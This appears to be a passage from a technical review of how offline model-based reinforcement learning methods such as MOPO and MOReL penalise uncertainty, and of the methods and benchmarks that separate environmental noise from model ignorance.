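The theoretical penalty based on total variation falls as the noise rises, because the two wider curves overlap more. The one based on Wasserstein distance stays the same, because every point still has to move by 0.1. But MOPO's practical penalty, which is the one the policy actually faces, rises tenfold.

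This comparison holds the model's error fixed. If the amount of data is fixed instead, as it is between A and B, the typical error in the mean grows with the noise. Total variation then stays the same, but Wasserstein distance rises from 0.01 to 0.1. Under Wasserstein distance, then, the theory does require a larger penalty in the noisy region, and MOPO's penalty rises by the same factor of ten.

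MOPO's penalty is too large by a factor of √n, where n is the number of observations in a region. That factor is 1 in C, 10 in A and B, and 100 in a region with ten thousand observations. Yu and colleagues advise a smaller λ if u overestimates the true error and a larger λ if u underestimates it, but a single λ cannot correct an overestimate that grows with the amount of data in each region.

Overestimating u does not break the guarantee that a policy's real return is at least as high as its penalised return. It weakens a companion result about how good the learned policy will be. Yu and colleagues prove that, for every policy π, the learned policy's return is at least

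η(π) − 2λ · ε(π)

where η(π) is the real return of π and ε(π) is the discounted total of u that π would collect in the model. If the model is perfect and u is zero, the learned policy must be as good as the best one. But in a random environment MOPO's practical estimate equals σ even for a perfect model. With σ = 1 at every step, γ = 0.99 and λ = 1, ε(π) is 100 and the result allows a shortfall of 200. Rewards between 0 and 1 can add up to at most 100, so the guarantee no longer guarantees anything.

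By the same result, the learned policy should do at least about as well as the policy that collected the data, because Yu and colleagues expect the model to be accurate where the data came from, which keeps ε small for that policy. A thousand trips have made the model accurate on the embankment but have not reduced σ there, so a robot whose log contains only successful trips along the embankment could learn to stop using it.

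MOReL's theory and practice also differ, though less. Kidambi and colleagues define "known" by total variation. If the model's mean is guaranteed to be within 0.1 of the truth in both B and C, a limit of 0.1 on total variation would make B known and C unknown. The practical detector uses the difference between the members' means, which is the same on average in B and C, so it treats the two regions alike.

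### Deterministic benchmarks hid the problem

The standard benchmark tasks, in which robots learn to run in a physics simulator called MuJoCo, have no environmental noise. Some of the datasets Kidambi and colleagues used came from policies with random noise added to their actions. That noise doesn't make the dynamics random, because the log records the action the robot took.

On tasks without real noise, a variance head can learn only from the model's own errors, so a high predicted variance indicates that the model fits badly. MOPO's penalty is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the model error in the theory on these tasks, though it can still miss errors where the variance head has no data to learn from.

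Yu and colleagues compared their penalty with one based on disagreement, measured as the largest distance between one ensemble member's mean prediction and the average of all the members' means. They also tried a penalty equal to the model's true prediction error, which they could compute from the simulator for two of the four tasks. Two tasks used "mixed" datasets, which hold the experience that a policy gathered during training. In the other two, the robot had to learn to jump, or to run at an angle, from data on running straight ahead. The table shows average returns.

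| Penalty | HalfCheetah, mixed | Walker2d, mixed | HalfCheetah, jumping | Ant, at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True prediction error | 6,984 | – | 3,819 | – |

The two practical penalties did equally well on the benchmark tasks. On the tasks that required new behaviour, the penalty based on predicted variance did better than the one based on disagreement, by about as much as the disagreement results varied from run to run. These results gave researchers no reason to avoid the variance heads.

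Later descriptions of MOPO are often unclear about what its penalty measures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that MOPO-style methods typically penalise epistemic uncertainty, which is estimated by ensemble disagreement and is distinct from the randomness of the environment. Benechehab and colleagues also write that MOPO relies on disagreement, although they give the correct formula later in the same paper. Luis and colleagues call the penalty the maximum aleatoric standard deviation, while *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as the variance of the predicted next state. These descriptions are nearly equivalent on a deterministic task, but in a noisy environment, a reader who thought the penalty was epistemic would wrongly expect it not to penalise the embankment.

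### How closely the penalties track model error

Lu and colleagues tested six penalties on two of the benchmark tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper. In the transfer test, they trained models on one dataset and measured the errors on datasets that different policies had collected in the same task. They computed the rank correlation between each penalty and the squared error of the predicted next state. A value of 1 means that ranking the predictions by penalty gives the same order as ranking them by error.

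In their other test, they examined the errors that are most important for a penalty to catch. They trained policies in the model without a penalty, kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed the model's steps in the real simulator to find the true errors.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, transfer | Hopper, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploited | Hopper, exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
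| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Largest difference between means (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The top four measures differ little, though the one that mixes both kinds of uncertainty does slightly better than the rest. We should expect this in a deterministic environment, where the predicted variances and the disagreement both carry information about the model's mistakes. All four do worse on the exploited HalfCheetah model, with correlations of about 0.6.

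The two weak measures compare the members' whole predicted distributions. One is the variance of the log-probabilities that the members assign to a sampled next state, and the other is the divergence of one member's bell curve from that of the other members combined. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and means δ apart, this divergence is δ²/(2σ²). When δ is 0.1, it falls from 0.5 to 0.005 as σ rises from 0.1 to 1. Total variation, the distance in the theory, also falls as noise rises, so a measure that behaves like it was among the worst at predicting squared error. Lu and colleagues attribute the poor results to the measures' sensitivity to badly estimated distributions, and note that the divergence was designed for online learning with much less data.

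They also used each penalty to detect the largest 10% of model errors. For the four better measures, a step with such an error received a higher penalty than a step without one about 90% of the time. When they used the penalties to detect the 10% of steps farthest from the training data, the figure was 76% to 79%. The penalties therefore track model error more closely than distance from the training data, so a policy may go far from the data where the model still predicts well.

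Using squared error as the ground truth depends on the environment being deterministic. Lu and colleagues justify it by showing that Wasserstein distance then reduces to the distance between the predicted and actual next states. In a noisy environment, the actual next state includes the gust. The expected squared error in each of the three regions would equal the square of the total spread, so the ensemble standard deviation would rank A, B and C perfectly by that error while still steering the policy away from B. Repeating the test on the embankment would therefore require the true average drift as the reference, which a log of single trips does not contain.

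Lu and colleagues' automatic search for the best settings also favoured the mixed penalties. Across 12 benchmark datasets, it selected the ensemble standard deviation or variance nine times and MOPO's penalty three times. It never selected MOReL's measure, the only one of the four leading measures that leaves out the predicted variances. Lu and colleagues note that offline model-based work had so far covered only deterministic environments, so their ranking may not hold in stochastic ones.

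### The return lost to noise is still unmeasured

Researchers have since applied the formula beyond simulated running. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) presents MOPO with the largest predicted standard deviation as its measure of uncertainty, and reports that the method often fails to match expert-level performance even when the dataset contains it. Patients respond differently to the same treatment, but that alone does not show that noise causes the penalty.

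But MOPO shows the same weakness where there is no noise. On a Hopper dataset that was half expert data, it scored 23.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100. Copying the recorded actions scored 111.9, and a similar model-based method without a penalty scored 56.0. Lu and colleagues later reached 105.8 on that dataset with MOPO's own penalty, using a λ of 39, simulated trajectories of 43 steps and 12 models. Since the better result came with a heavier penalty, too much caution probably didn't cause the original low score.

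A policy can also be too cautious about epistemic uncertainty. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) describes methods that maximise the expected return under the worst plausible model. These methods do not penalise noise, because an expected return already averages over it, but they may perform worse in most situations to guard against a very unlikely one. A policy could avoid the embankment for this reason even if the two kinds of uncertainty were perfectly separated.

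*MDP Playground* (2019), a set of small artificial tasks for testing reinforcement learning, varies the noise directly. As transitions became more random, the return during training fell gradually, while the return in separate evaluation runs was less sensitive. The algorithms collected their own data online and had no uncertainty penalty. One of them, A3C, may even have benefited because the noise led to more exploration.

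Those results show that noise affects learning, but they cannot show what a penalty adds. The experiments on MOPO and MOReL have a penalty but no environmental noise. The arithmetic makes the direction of the effect clear, but none of this work measures how much return an offline policy loses in practice because its penalty includes noise.

To isolate the cause, an experiment would have to raise the noise while keeping the size and coverage of the dataset fixed. Noise can make a task harder for every policy and also makes the model less accurate, so comparing returns across noise levels would not be enough. At each noise level, the experiment would need to train two policies with the same dynamics model, one with a penalty on total spread and the other with a penalty on the true distance between the model and the environment, which a simulator can supply. Each penalty would need its own best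 λ, since a weight chosen for one scale of uncertainty could make the other penalty seem too cautious. The remaining difference between the two policies' returns would be the return lost by penalising the noise.

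## Methods for separating the two kinds

Outside a simulator, a penalty that leaves out the noise needs an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Researchers get one by comparing several models, by training one network to output its own epistemic uncertainty, by measuring how far an input lies from the training data, or by subtracting a noise estimate from the prediction error. A useful test for all these methods is to make the noise ten times as large, keep the number and location of the observations fixed, and measure how the epistemic estimate changes.

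### Disagreement between models

An ensemble runs a state and an action through each of its K networks and splits the total variance into the average variance the networks predict and the variance due to their disagreement. If the noise's standard deviation grows tenfold, the average predicted variance grows a hundredfold. By the σ/√n rule, the disagreement variance does too if the networks train on different resamples. A penalty on disagreement would therefore still rise with the wind on the embankment, but it would shrink with more trips.

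Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Charpentier and colleagues describe running it K times, switching off a random part of the network on each pass, and combining the K means and variances as if they came from K ensemble members. They cite a proof that the epistemic estimate from dropout does not concentrate as data accumulate. A penalty based on it could therefore stay high on the embankment after any number of trips, even on a windless day. They found no explicit proof or experimental evidence that the estimate from ensembles shrinks with more data in reinforcement learning.

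Both methods usually assume that the noise follows a bell curve. If gusts push the robot either 6 centimetres left or 6 centimetres right, the best-fitting bell curve is centred between the two, where the robot never ends up. Van Katwyk and Bergen's HybridFlow replaces the variance head with a normalising flow, a network that learns an invertible transformation from a simple distribution to the distribution of outcomes at each input. It draws many outcomes from the flow and uses their variance as the noise estimate. A separate predictor, either an ensemble or a dropout network, takes the original input and the flow's internal representation and supplies the mean and the epistemic variance. The epistemic estimate therefore responds to noise much as it normally would for that type of predictor.

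### Entropy and mutual information

For predictions of distinct outcomes, such as heads or tails, the usual measure of spread is entropy. The program averages the members' predicted probabilities and computes the entropy of that average, which is the total uncertainty. It also averages the members' individual entropies, which gives the noise estimate. The total minus the noise estimate is the mutual information. The table shows the values, in nats, for two models that predict the same coin toss.

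| | Both predict 50/50 | One certain of heads, the other of tails | One certain of heads, the other 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Total entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.562 |
| Average entropy (noise) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.347 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.693 | 0.216 |

If two models both give an outcome a probability of 0.5, their averaged prediction has the same entropy as it would if one model gave 1 and the other gave 0. The entropy decomposition attributes all of that entropy to noise in the first case and to ignorance in the second.

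A small ensemble can produce only some combinations of the two estimates. If both models in the example are certain, the mutual information is either 0 or 0.693, with nothing in between. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, map out the impossible combinations. They show that the restriction applies where the average entropy is below ln 2/N, for N members. For five members, that is 0.139 nats. (They prove the exact shape of the boundary for two outcomes and support it with simulations for more.)

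The restriction matters most when the models are confident. Suppose four of five members are certain that the robot will stay on the path, and the fifth gives it a 10% chance of falling off. The average entropy is 0.065 and the mutual information is 0.033. All the uncertainty comes from one member disagreeing with the others, yet the formula counts two thirds of it as noise. In Christensen and colleagues' image-classification experiments, the epistemic share of the total fell to about a fifth in the largest networks and rose when members were added to the ensemble.

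The same subtraction works for a dynamics model, where the outcome is the next state. Caron and colleagues start from the information gain, which is how much an observed next state reduces the uncertainty about the model. Computing it directly would mean waiting for the next state and then updating the model. But mutual information is symmetric. What the next state is expected to reveal about the model equals what knowing the right model would reveal about the next state, and the second quantity requires only the members' predictions. This is the expected information gain:

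entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

The mutual information computed from the three members' predictions is about 0.03 nats on the embankment and about 1.1 nats on the sheltered path, so it ranks the robot's two paths in the same order as disagreement does. It stays the same when the noise and the spread of the members' means both grow tenfold, as the three-region example showed.

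However, the mutual information on the sheltered path is already at its maximum, because it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of members, and ln 3 is 1.10. If the members' means were ten times as far apart, the disagreement variance would rise a hundredfold, but the mutual information would barely change. It can show that the three models disagree, but not whether their predictions are 12 or 120 centimetres apart. A penalty may need to reflect that distance, since the larger error is more likely to send the robot over the edge.

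Caron and colleagues prove that the information gain converges to zero as data accumulate, if the model's assumptions allow it to learn the true dynamics. The speed depends on how smooth the dynamics are. For Gaussian processes, they find that the gain falls as n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of data points, d is the number of input dimensions and α measures smoothness. When d and α are both 2, halving the gain takes eight times the data.

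The data also have to be informative. Young calls some epistemic uncertainty mechanism-reducible, meaning that only a different source of data would remove it, not more data of the same kind. If the robot has always driven the embankment slowly, two models may make the same predictions for every logged trip but different predictions for full speed. More slow trips would not resolve that difference, so a penalty on fast driving should stay.

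### Evidential networks

An evidential network takes a state and action and outputs a distribution over distributions in a single pass. For a coin, this is a distribution over the probability of heads. A flat distribution and one that reflects 100 heads and 100 tails both predict heads with probability one half, but the epistemic variance is 1/12 for the first and about 0.001 for the second.

For continuous outcomes, evidential networks use the four-parameter design introduced earlier, with an expected noise variance of β/(α − 1) and an epistemic variance of β/(ν(α − 1)). Ideally, ν reflects the amount of nearby data. Increasing the noise's standard deviation tenfold would then multiply both variances by a hundred, as in a well-trained ensemble, and leave ν unchanged. Charpentier and colleagues compare dropout, ensembles, evidential networks and deep kernels, which combine a neural network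 with a Gaussian process. In their summary, only evidential networks meet all their requirements, which include becoming more certain with experience and less certain in unfamiliar environments.

But it is hard to make ν reflect the amount of data. Averaging over the network's output gives a single predicted distribution for the next observation, whose shape depends on α and whose width, for a given α, depends only on β(1 + 1/ν). Different values of β and ν can therefore produce identical predictions. With α = 2:

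| | β = 1, ν = 1 | β = 1.8, ν = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 1 | 1.8 |
| Epistemic variance | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total variance | 2 | 2 |

Both settings give every possible outcome the same probability, so a loss that only rewards accurate predictions cannot favour either of them. An extra term in the loss determines which one is selected, so the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on how the designer wrote that term. A user who wants to subtract λ times the epistemic part should check it against regions where the amount of data is known.

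### Distance from the training data

A Gaussian process treats an unknown function as random and assumes that its values at nearby inputs are similar. Given the training data, it outputs a mean and an epistemic variance at any new input. The variance is low near the data and returns to its starting value far from them. At a single location with n observations, noise variance σ² and starting variance v, and no other data nearby, it is

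vσ² / (σ² + nv)

With v = 1 and 100 observations, increasing the noise σ from 0.1 to 1 increases the epistemic standard deviation almost tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.0995. With one observation, the same change increases it only about sevenfold, from 0.0995 to 0.71, because it can never exceed its starting value of 1.

The σ in this formula is the noise level that the model assumes. The observed outcomes affect the variance only through the choice of settings such as σ. The simplest Gaussian processes assume one noise level everywhere, so they give the embankment the same epistemic variance as a calm path that the robot has driven equally often. This is convenient for an uncertainty penalty because local gusts cannot raise it. However, these models do not account for the average drift being less certain where the wind is stronger, given the same number of trips.

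Exact Gaussian processes are practical only for small datasets, because fitting one to n observations takes on the order of n³ operations. Caron and colleagues note that a dynamics model also needs a separate process for each component of the state. A variational approximation summarises the data by m representative inputs, called inducing points, which reduces the number of operations to about m³. For 10,000 transitions and 500 inducing points, that is roughly 10⁸ operations instead of 10¹². Variational deep kernels place the inducing points in the hidden space of a neural network. On a simple exploration task with 50 states in a row, Caron and colleagues found that Gaussian processes and deep kernels did only slightly better than an ensemble.

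*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), which makes this idea practical for large networks. SNGP replaces a network's final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance depends on the input's distance from the training data in the hidden space. That distance is useful only if the hidden layers keep different inputs apart. If they map the sheltered path to the same point as the embankment, a thousand trips along one will make the model confident about the other. SNGP therefore limits how much each layer can stretch its input (spectral normalisation), which roughly preserves distances in networks with skip connections.

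SNGP approximates the Gaussian process with a fixed set of random features to keep the computation manageable. DUE uses variational inducing points instead, and *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) describes this as the only major difference between the two methods.

In classification, the effect of noise on SNGP's uncertainty estimate depends on whether uncertainty is measured in log-odds or probabilities. SNGP's approximation weights each training example by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, so a fair coin gets the highest weight. After 100 tosses, ignoring the prior, the standard deviation of the estimated log-odds is 0.2 for a fair coin and 1.0 for a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Converting to probabilities reverses the order, giving 0.05 for the fair coin and 0.01 for the biased one. A penalty computed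 on the log-odds would therefore be lower where outcomes are noisier.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, reports that SNGP matches a deep ensemble in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs, with close to the compute of one forward pass. But it also reports that SNGP misses the uncertainty between different solutions that training could have found. An ensemble samples several such solutions, while SNGP has a single set of hidden layers and models uncertainty only in the final layer.

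### The noisy television

Researchers on exploration encountered the problem of mistaking noise for ignorance long before it became a concern in offline learning. In their standard example, a curious system rewarded for prediction error finds a television showing random static and may keep watching it indefinitely. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, trace this noisy-television problem to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991.

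An uncertainty penalty subtracts the same kind of estimate that an exploration bonus adds, so both go wrong when the estimate counts random noise as missing knowledge. A measure that excludes this noise should stop an exploring agent from fixating on a television that shows random images, and should also stop a robot from avoiding gusts merely because they are unpredictable.

Caron and colleagues tested whether mutual information, also called expected information gain, can separate the two kinds. Their regression example had already shown that predictive entropy is high where the noise is strong, while expected information gain is high where data are missing. They then changed Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, so that the noise was strongest at high speed and near the valley floor. As an ensemble learned the dynamics,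 the prediction error and the entropy levelled off well above zero. The expected information gain fell towards zero, in much the same way whether the noise was uneven or uniform.

A system that planned in its learned model solved the task in 18 of 20 runs when noise was uneven and 17 of 20 when it was the same everywhere, using expected information gain as the bonus. With entropy as the bonus, it solved the task in 8 and 10 runs. Uneven noise explains little of this gap, since entropy did almost as badly when the noise was constant. Although constant noise doesn't attract the system to any particular place, it may leave a large bonus that hardly varies between states and never fades. Such a bonus would give the system little guidance and compete with the reward for reaching the goal.

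A bonus for ensemble disagreement does not always stop an agent from seeking out noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents an extra action that filled the next observation with random content. The bonus still worked in MiniGrid, a set of small rooms joined by doors. In the video game Mario, it failed when the action replaced the screen with random photographs, and did worse with random pixels. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty estimate breaks down when the action can produce a large number of new states. Each random image is new to the ensemble members, so they may keep disagreeing about it. Random network distillation, another popular bonus, failed in both settings. It leaves out the dynamics and measures how well one network can imitate another, fixed network on the current observation, but the first network has not been trained on each new random image.

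### Subtracting the noise from the error

The solution that Mavor-Parker and colleagues propose, called an aleatoric mapping agent, needs only one network with a mean output and a variance head. The bonus for a transition is

squared prediction error − η × predicted noise variance

where η controls how much noise to subtract. If the mean and the variance are correct and η is 1, the average bonus is zero however strong the noise. Individual transitions still vary. A gust of two standard deviations gives a bonus of 3σ², and a perfectly average outcome gives −σ², but these cancel over many visits.

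In one test of the idea, a network learned from pairs of handwritten digits in which a 0 always led to the same image and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward based on plain prediction error stayed much higher for the random pairs, while the corrected bonus became about equal for both kinds. In MiniGrid, the new method explored almost as well with the television as without it, and in Mario it was the only method tested that did not get trapped by the television.

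However, the results depended on how much noise the method subtracted. Besides η, the method has a setting that multiplies the variance term in the training loss. Lowering this setting to 0.1 makes the predicted variance that minimizes the loss ten times the true noise. Dividing η by the setting gives the multiple of the noise that the bonus subtracts in theory. The results below are arranged by that multiple, with MiniGrid measured in new states visited and Mario in distance covered.

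| Multiple of noise subtracted | MiniGrid, no TV | MiniGrid, TV | Mario, no TV | Mario, TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 115 | 107 | 598 | 641 |
| 10 | 100 | 92 | – | – |
| 5 | 100 | 70 | – | – |
| 2 | – | – | 616 | 715 |
| 1 | 85 | 5 | 725 | 814 |
| 0.5 | – | – | 568 | 516 |
| 0.2 | – | – | 1,092 | 451 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 3 | – | – |

In Mario, subtracting the theoretical amount of noise was enough. In MiniGrid, the same setting left the system stuck at the television, and it explored well only when the method subtracted at least five times that amount. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute this to MiniGrid's sparse observations, which lead the network to predict too little noise. They also limited the MiniGrid bonus to between 0 and 1, so subtracting too much could not make it negative.

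Subtracting too much does little harm in exploration, where the system only explores less in some places it could have learned from, but it is dangerous in a penalty. If the method subtracts twenty times the noise, the penalty disappears wherever the variance head predicts even moderate noise, including places where the mean is badly wrong. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also warn that noise estimates may be unreliable far from the training data, where an offline policy most needs the penalty.

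The bonus is also limited offline because it requires the actual next state, which an exploring robot observes but a policy training inside a learned model can only simulate. DEUP (direct epistemic uncertainty prediction), which Mavor-Parker and colleagues describe as a similar approach announced shortly after theirs, avoids this by training a second model to predict the first model's squared error from the state and action. It then subtracts an estimate of the noise variance. The second model must learn from errors on data that the first did not train on and so cannot have memorised. With ten times the noise, the predicted error and the noise estimate both rise a hundredfold, and their difference rises only if the predicted mean becomes less accurate. However, a small difference between two large estimates is very imprecise. If the predicted error on the embankment is 38 and the noise estimate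 is 36, a 5% mistake in the noise estimate changes the result from 2 to 0.2 or 3.8.

Both methods can in principle detect a mistake that all ensemble members share, because they compare the prediction with reality, but only if the noise estimate does not depend on the model's own errors. For example, if the loose kerbstone always knocks the robot 5 centimetres to the left, the model does not predict this, and the true noise variance is 1, then the average squared error is 25 + 1 = 26. A variance head that treats the model's error as noise also predicts 26, so the difference is zero instead of 25, even though the model still has something to learn.

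### The identifiability objection

The kerbstone is an example of a general difficulty. A single predictive distribution does not show which kind of uncertainty it contains. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, state this with two definitions. The aleatoric uncertainty is the entropy of the true distribution p*, and the epistemic uncertainty is the divergence of the model's prediction p from p*:

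D(p* ‖ p) = Σ p* ln(p*/p)

A model that predicts 50/50 has zero epistemic uncertainty if the coin is fair, but if the coin has two heads, its epistemic uncertainty is ln 2 (0.693) and there is no aleatoric uncertainty. The prediction is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the prediction can distinguish them. Mukherjee and colleagues credit the formal result to *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025). That paper also found that uncertainty estimators for language models work well on questions with one answer but do little better than chance on ambiguous ones.

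One reply is to use several models and measure their disagreement. If one model predicts heads for the coin and another predicts tails, their disagreement provides information that their 50/50 average does not. A single fixed model has no other model to disagree with, so its mutual information is always zero. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) stresses that this zero shows only that the formula cannot express the model's epistemic uncertainty, and lists DEUP's approach of predicting errors among the alternatives. Using several models still depends on the quality of the ensemble. If every member predicts 50/50 for the two-headed coin, the decomposition wrongly labels all the uncertainty as noise.

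Another method is to obtain labels of ambiguity from outside the model. When five people label a text and three choose "positive" and two "unknown", the entropy of their answers is 0.67 nats, which estimates the noise without using any model's prediction. Mukherjee and colleagues train one output on this entropy and another on the model's prediction error, with separate parameters so that training one cannot change the other. They acknowledge that separate training does not guarantee that each output measures the kind of uncertainty it is meant to. In particular, the prediction error can still include noise. For a text whose true probability of being "positive" is 0.6, even a perfect prediction differs from a label of 0 or 1 by at least 0.4, so the output meant to measure epistemic uncertainty would rise with the ambiguity. For a robot, the equivalent outside label would be a measurement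 of how much the wind varies at each point, taken independently of the dynamics model.

Observing the same input repeatedly separates the two kinds more directly. Suppose one bag holds 1,000 fair coins and another holds 500 two-headed and 500 two-tailed coins. Tossing each coin once gives about 500 heads from either bag. With two tosses per coin, about half the fair coins give the same result twice, while every coin in the second bag does. The uncertainty about the fair coins is noise, but the uncertainty about the second bag would disappear if a model could tell its two types of coin apart.

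*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) calibrates a model on groups of k independent labels for each input. This guarantees that, among all inputs with the same prediction, the estimated noise matches the true average noise. Small values of k help, but k must be at least 2, and the amount of data needed grows with the number of possible labels raised to the power k. For ten possible labels, that number is 100 at k = 2 and 1,000 at k = 3.

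Repeated trips would also solve the kerbstone problem. Half the average squared difference between the outcomes of two trips from the same state with the same action estimates the noise variance without using the model's predictions. Since the stone knocks the robot the same way every time, the estimate would be 1, and the remaining 25 of the squared error would correctly count as model error. But a robot's log almost never contains the same continuous state and action twice. The nearest substitute is to compare trips that passed within a few centimetres of each other, but if the drift changes quickly with position, as it does next to a loose stone, part of that change would again count as noise.

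## How well the separation works when it is tested

If a method separates the two kinds of uncertainty, an input that is noisy but well explored should get a high aleatoric estimate and a low epistemic one. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) found little sign of this in the first large benchmark, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They split the uncertainty of twelve methods, including ensembles, dropout, SNGP and evidential networks, into average entropy (aleatoric) and mutual information (epistemic). On the ImageNet image dataset, the rank correlation between the two estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

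Researchers call this dependence between the estimates entanglement. If it were equally strong in a dynamics model, removing the noise from a penalty would achieve little, because the states with the most disagreement would mostly be the noisiest ones.

### How much correlation is correct

A correlation of zero between the two estimates would usually be wrong too. With equal data, the mean is less certain where the noise is stronger, because its standard error is σ/√n. Uneven data coverage can add to this. Mucsányi and colleagues note that ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous images, so epistemic uncertainty is highest for the images that are hardest to label. A robot's log may have the same pattern if operators kept the robot off windy paths.

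Mucsányi and colleagues estimated how much correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is inevitable on ImageNet by comparing the models' epistemic estimates with the disagreement among people who had labelled the same images. The rank correlation was at most 0.45, so they attributed any correlation beyond that to the methods. But human disagreement is an imprecise measure of the noise, and for almost every method even the best estimate had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with it. The true correlation could therefore be higher than 0.45, or lower if the epistemic estimates partly reflected noise.

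Estimates of the two uncertainties can be much less entangled. Mucsányi and colleagues paired an ordinary classifier's uncertainty with a measure of distance from the training data and found a correlation of only 0.15.

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, prove that if the true uncertainties are correlated within a dataset, accurate estimates must be correlated too. They also call a high correlation on a dataset like ImageNet a sign of a well-calibrated model. The proof doesn't fully support this claim, because it doesn't establish how high the correlation should be.

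They propose instead that an estimate should rise when its own kind of uncertainty rises and should not respond when only the other kind changes. Most earlier tests checked only the first requirement, which total uncertainty can meet for both kinds because it rises with either.

### Testing against known uncertainty

On real data, nobody knows the true epistemic uncertainty. Wizgall and colleagues therefore use the 13 datasets described earlier, which pair real inputs, from subjects such as the strength of concrete, with generated outputs. The functions that generated the outputs came from three families: Gaussian processes, sums of regression trees, and small neural networks. The noise was constant, steadily rising in one direction, high in two separate regions, or different on either side of a boundary. The training data covered the whole range of inputs in half the tasks and left out the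 outermost fifth in the other half. This gave 13 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 312 tasks, each repeated with ten random seeds.

Wizgall and colleagues knew the family of functions and the noise, so they could compute which functions remained plausible given the training data. The spread of these functions' values at an input is the true posterior variance. They confirmed that the middle 90% of these values contained the true value 90% of the time.

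They then tested 17 methods by measuring the rank correlation between each method's estimates and the true values. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. If the estimates and true values are related as two jointly normal variables would be, a method with a rank correlation of 0.69 puts two randomly chosen inputs in the right order about 75% of the time. At 0.16, this falls to 55%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The range for aleatoric uncertainty corresponds to 64% to 84%.

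The two methods that came closest to the truth on both kinds of uncertainty were a version of SNGP with an added noise output and VLGP, a variational Gaussian process that models the noise with a second process. The two worst methods for epistemic uncertainty were an evidential network and DEUP, which predicts the model's error and subtracts the noise. DEUP was at a disadvantage because the tasks, like a robot's log, contain no repeated measurements from which to estimate the noise at each input. It therefore subtracted a single noise level everywhere, and local differences in noise remained in its epistemic estimate.

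Methods did better when the true function came from a family like their own. Tree-based methods, for example, gained about four places in the ranking on functions made of trees. But the best and worst methods were the same for all three families of functions.

Every method's epistemic estimate tracked the posterior variance more closely than it tracked the expected error of the model's prediction. The expected error also includes the deployment gap, which is the distance between the prediction and the average plausible function. The estimates therefore tended to miss mistakes shared by every ensemble member, such as failing to learn the kerbstone.

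Limiting how much each layer can stretch its input, as SNGP does, also helped other methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single network. The correlation between their estimates and the expected error rose by 0.10 to 0.11. The limit did not help ensembles or dropout, which estimate epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement among several predictions.

### Excess entanglement

To judge whether a method's two estimates are too closely related, Wizgall and colleagues subtract the correlation that should be there:

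excess entanglement = correlation of the two estimates − correlation of the two true uncertainties

How well the separation works depends on what counts as the true epistemic uncertainty. The table compares three definitions: the posterior variance, the expected squared error over all plausible functions, and the actual squared error for the one function that generated the data.

| Method | Correlation of estimates | Excess, posterior variance | Excess, expected error | Excess, actual error |
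|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, same data | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 | +0.22 |
| Ensemble, resampled data | 0.35 | −0.07 | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| SNGP with noise output | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 | +0.32 |
| Dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 | +0.37 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 | +0.44 |
| Evidential boosted trees | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 | +0.85 |

An ensemble's estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty have a correlation of 0.36. The true correlation is 0.42 when epistemic uncertainty is defined as the posterior variance, 0.26 when it is the expected error, and 0.14 when it is the actual error. The ensemble's estimates are therefore slightly less correlated than they should be by the first definition and too correlated by the other two. The deployment gap depends on where the model fits badly, which has less to do with the noise, so including it weakens the true correlation.

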